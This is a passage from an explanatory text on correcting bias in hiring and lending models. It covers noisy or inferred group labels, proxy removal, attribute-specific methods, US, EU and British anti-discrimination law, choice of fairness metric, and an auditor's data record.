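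### Correcting with wrong or inferred labels

Random errors in the group labels make a gap look smaller than it is and send part of the correction to the wrong group. In the earlier example, a model selects 250 of 500 people in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, but a clerk has swapped 10% of the labels in each group, so the file shows 245 selected in A and 205 in B. To close this gap, the employer selects 40 more people labelled B, spread evenly among the ones it had rejected.

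The file now shows 245 places for each group. But about 3 of the 40 extra places went to members of A labelled as B, and members of B labelled as A got none. The true rates are 50.7% for A and 47.3% for B. The correction removed two thirds of the gap and left 3.4 percentage points that the employer cannot see. This is consistent with *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019), which identifies conditions under which correction after training still reduces bias when some labels are wrong.

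In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculated how large the hidden gap can become. Suppose a model selects every labelled group at the same rate, a share γ of a group's members have the wrong label, and the errors leave the group's size unchanged. The group's true selection rate can then differ from the overall rate by at most γ, even if the errors are not random. With 10% wrong labels, the limit is 10 percentage points, which is enough to conceal a serious disparity.

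To remove that uncertainty, Wang and colleagues developed two stricter methods. One requires equal treatment for every possible set of true groups close enough to the labelled ones. The other uses a small sample with both true and wrong labels to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. They tested both methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on credit card data from Taiwan, with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong.

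On average, both methods met the fairness target for the true groups at every level of label error. Ordinary correction met it for the labelled groups but missed it for the true groups by a growing margin as label errors increased. The stricter methods made more wrong predictions in exchange, and the one that considers every possible set of groups generally made the most. With correct labels, meeting the target would have barely raised the error rate on Adult, from 14.5% with no correction to 14.6%. In the credit data, the groups were education levels, which none of the closed lists discussed earlier protects. Such groups are adequate for testing the mathematics, but they are little help in understanding how errors arise in data on race.

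In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) assume that the developer knows how often members of each group are mislabelled as members of each other group. Their method uses these rates to estimate the true impact ratio during training. If the developer requires a ratio of at least τ, the trained model will, with high probability, have a true ratio of at least τ − 3δ, where δ is a small tolerance.

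They tested this after relabelling 30% of the women in Adult as men and 10% of the men as women:

| Method | Accuracy | Impact ratio by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 0.31 |
| Correction that ignores label errors | 76% | 0.68 |
| Correction that uses the known error rates | 76% | 0.85 |

Knowing the error rates helped a great deal here without reducing accuracy further. On COMPAS, the same method raised the lowest ratio for any racial group from 0.66 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 67% to 55%. That is only slightly better than always predicting the more common outcome, which would be right about 53% of the time.

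Celis and colleagues calculated the ratios from test data with the same kind of wrong labels, so the true ratio behind the 0.85 is probably lower. The mathematical guarantee is also weak in practice, because the constants in the proof are so conservative that a dataset like Adult would need billions of records before the guarantee meant much. It weakens further when few members of a group receive the favourable decision, which would rule it out for the 20 trans women. It also assumes that errors depend only on a person's true group, whereas real errors often depend on a person's name, address or appearance.

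Missing labels may do less harm than wrong ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a correction on celebrity photographs, for which ordinary training produced a gap of 52.8 points between groups. After correction, the gap was 28.3 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, but 53.1 when 30% were wrong, which was no improvement. When 30% of the labels were deleted instead, the gap was 28.0. An employer whose applicants leave a question blank may therefore do better to keep the blanks than to have a clerk guess. However, the deletions were random, and applicants who expect discrimination may be the most likely to leave a question blank.

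Inferring everyone's group creates a further problem. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equal rates for the most likely group do not, in general, produce equal rates for the true one. The bank with two postcode areas shows why. Most applicants in the North belong to group A and most in the South to group B. A developer without ethnic data assigns everyone in the North to A and everyone in the South to B, then makes the model approve 60% in each area:

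| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 320 of 500 | 10 of 50 | 60% |
| South | 80 of 100 | 190 of 350 | 60% |
| Total | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | |

The inferred groups have equal rates, but the true impact ratio is 0.75. The model treats A better than B within both areas, and a label based on the area cannot reveal that.

### Removing proxies

Some developers try to avoid all this by deleting the features that reveal the protected attribute, but this can remove information the employer needs. In the warehouse example, 200 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women had a forklift licence, so the licence partly reveals sex. The employer selected 118 people, all with a licence. If it deleted the licence column and chose 118 applicants at random, men and women would have equal chances, but only about 44 of the 118 could drive a forklift. A better way to help women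 without a licence would be to ask whether the job requires one from the first day or whether the employer could train people.

Deletion can also leave combinations of columns intact. In the example of the boys' school that began to admit girls, a developer who checked columns one at a time might keep both the school and the leaving year, which the model could combine to identify 60 men.

Weakening proxies may still be justified when the recorded outcomes are biased, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups has difficulty learning a bias against one of them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured how well the other columns in several datasets predict the protected attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adult scored above 0.9 for gender, and COMPAS scored below 0.7. When the researchers made the training outcomes increasingly biased, models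 with strong proxies became much less fair, but on COMPAS even the greatest bias made no significant difference.

A developer loses little by deleting a proxy that predicts the outcome only because it reveals the protected attribute, but should keep a proxy that measures a real requirement of the job.

### Methods that suit one attribute and not another

Most of these methods treat protected attributes as interchangeable, so a developer can apply the same method to sex, race or any other attribute. Angelina Wang criticizes this in *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025). Her clearest example is a test for stereotypes in language models. Its designers took sentences expressing real stereotypes, such as the idea that women should not work in science, and applied every sentence to every group. One resulting sentence said that Asians should not work in science, which is close to the opposite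 of the usual stereotype. A model could improve its score on such sentences without becoming less prejudiced.

Some methods rely on facts that hold for one attribute but not another. The US method of estimating race from surnames and addresses would not work for sex, because men and women share surnames and mostly live in the same places. Researchers also test for bias by changing the name on a CV. Wang recalls reviewers asking for such a test for disability, which a name does not reveal.

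The categories also differ. Dividing Americans into Black and white leaves out 11% of the population, while dividing them into men and women leaves out 1% to 2%. Counting someone with a Black and a white parent in both groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. A single lower pass mark for disabled applicants would treat a blind applicant and one with chronic pain as if they faced the same obstacle, when an accessible test might remove the obstacle for only one of them.

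A correction should not always aim for identical treatment. Wang imagines a chatbot that teaches algebra. It should probably give boys and girls the same lessons. But some pupils learn better from problems that fit their language and culture, so forcing the chatbot to ignore these differences could make its teaching worse.

Wang's argument relies more on examples like these than on measurements. She cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling changes in data, which had inconsistent results across datasets and attributes. She also cites studies in which hate speech detectors built for a particular group worked better than general ones. But she accepts that many methods transfer well. For example, researchers can measure a pay gap for disabled workers much as they measure one for women, and doing so may draw attention to a neglected group. She asks only that anyone who moves a method from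 one attribute to another explain why it still fits.

### Legal limits on treating groups differently

If a company uses separate pass marks for different groups, two applicants with 62 points can get different decisions because of their race or sex. A correction meant to prevent indirect discrimination may then be direct discrimination.

Under the US Constitution, a government agency that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a "compelling" interest and a narrowly tailored measure. Classification by sex faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an "important" interest and a substantial link between the measure and its aim. Wang concludes that governments may have more freedom to use gender in an algorithm than to use race. For age and disability, the Supreme Court usually requires only that the distinction be rational.

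These constitutional tests do not bind private employers, but Title VII does. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, in which employment offices ranked people only against others of the same race. Chen and colleagues tested 11 methods, one of which changes feature values while preserving each person's rank within their group. An employer that changed applicants' data this way before scoring them would come close to doing what Congress banned.

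The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it added that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. By analogy, redesigning a model before anyone applies is safer than changing its decisions afterwards. The case did not involve software, so it leaves open how far a developer may use a race column in training.

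EU law allows but does not require member states to adopt positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantage. The limits come mainly from cases about sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to prefer a less qualified candidate. Software that automatically gave women a lower pass mark would face the objections in both *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*, because nobody would consider the individual case and a weaker candidate could win.

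Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if the candidates are equally qualified and the step is proportionate. The employer may not have a policy of favouring the group. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), a police force treated more than 100 candidates as equal because they all passed an interview, then favoured those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man. An employer that treated everyone above a model's pass mark as equally qualified could make the same mistake.

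The table shows how the position on separate pass marks in private hiring changes with the ground:

| Ground | US federal law | EU law | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Forbidden | Only within national rules on positive action | Forbidden, apart from choosing between equally qualified candidates |
| Sex | Forbidden | As above, with individual assessment | As above |
| Disability | An employer may favour disabled applicants | Depends on national law | An employer may favour disabled applicants |
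| Age | An employer may favour older applicants | Needs a justification or positive action | Needs a justification, apart from choosing between equally qualified candidates |

The British employer therefore cannot simply lower the pass mark for its trans applicants, but it can remove the rule that marks people down when their current name differs from the one on an old certificate. This change favours no group and also helps people who changed their name when they married.

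### Whether a correction should preserve existing differences

A developer also has to choose a measure of equality. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics into two kinds. They call a metric, such as equal opportunity, bias-preserving if a model that reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly would always pass it. Statistical parity is bias-transforming, because even that model can fail it if the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

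Of the 200 job applicants, a perfect model would shortlist exactly the 72 men and 32 women whom the employer considered able. Shortlisting all of them would satisfy equal opportunity, but the selection rates would be 60% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio would be 0.67, lower than the original model's 0.70. If the employer had underrated 12 able women, the model would reject them too and still satisfy equal opportunity.

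Wachter and her co-authors argue that bias-preserving metrics fit poorly with EU law, which they read as aiming at substantive equality, meaning real equality of opportunity and not just consistent treatment. In their view, if past decisions were unequal, a company that uses such a metric is choosing to continue that inequality and should have to justify the choice. They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares each group's share of accepted applicants with its share of rejected applicants within relevant categories, such as people applying for the same job.

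Others argue that recorded outcomes often contain real information. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equal opportunity in 2016, criticised statistical parity because it can rule out a perfectly accurate model. An employer could also satisfy parity by choosing men carefully and women at random. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women can do the job, equal selection rates would mean rejecting able men, accepting women who cannot do it, or both. EU law does not demand equal rates in every case, because it permits positive action without requiring it and lets employers justify an unequal effect.

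The better choice of metric depends on where the outcomes came from. Whether someone repaid a loan is a fairly reliable fact, though it is known only for people who got one. A manager's rating of someone's ability is easier to distort, so the case for a bias-transforming metric is stronger there. Conditional comparisons also depend on the source of the data. If an employer compares applicants who have similar past performance ratings, and those ratings are biased, the bias will be counted as a legitimate difference. An employer can use a parity metric without setting separate pass marks, by using it to find a gap and then looking for a criterion to change.

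### A record for the auditor

An auditor should write down which data represents each legal ground, who supplied it and what it leaves out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a similar document, a data bias profile, for describing weaknesses in a dataset. For the British employer, part of the record might look like this:

| Legal ground | Columns | Label source | Groups compared | Known gaps |
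|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sex at birth | Applicants' own answers | 480 women, 520 men | No data on how recruiters perceived applicants |
| Gender reassignment | Trans or not | Applicants' own answers | 20 trans, 980 others | Rate for trans applicants uncertain (1% to 32%); no trans men |
| Race | Ethnicity, nationality | Applicants' own answers, passports | Each group with at least 30 people | No data on national origins; smaller groups reported as counts |
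| Disability | Disabled or not | Applicants' own answers | Disabled, not disabled | Carers not identified; different conditions merged |
| Pregnancy and maternity | None | None | None | Not tested |
| Religion or belief | None | None | None | Not tested, but auditor reviewed a question about weekend work |

Age, sexual orientation, and marriage and civil partnership each need a separate row. If the employer corrects the model, the auditor should also record the method, the column it equalises and whether the employer needs that column for each new applicant. The auditor should then repeat the test for every ground that has data, including those the correction did not target.
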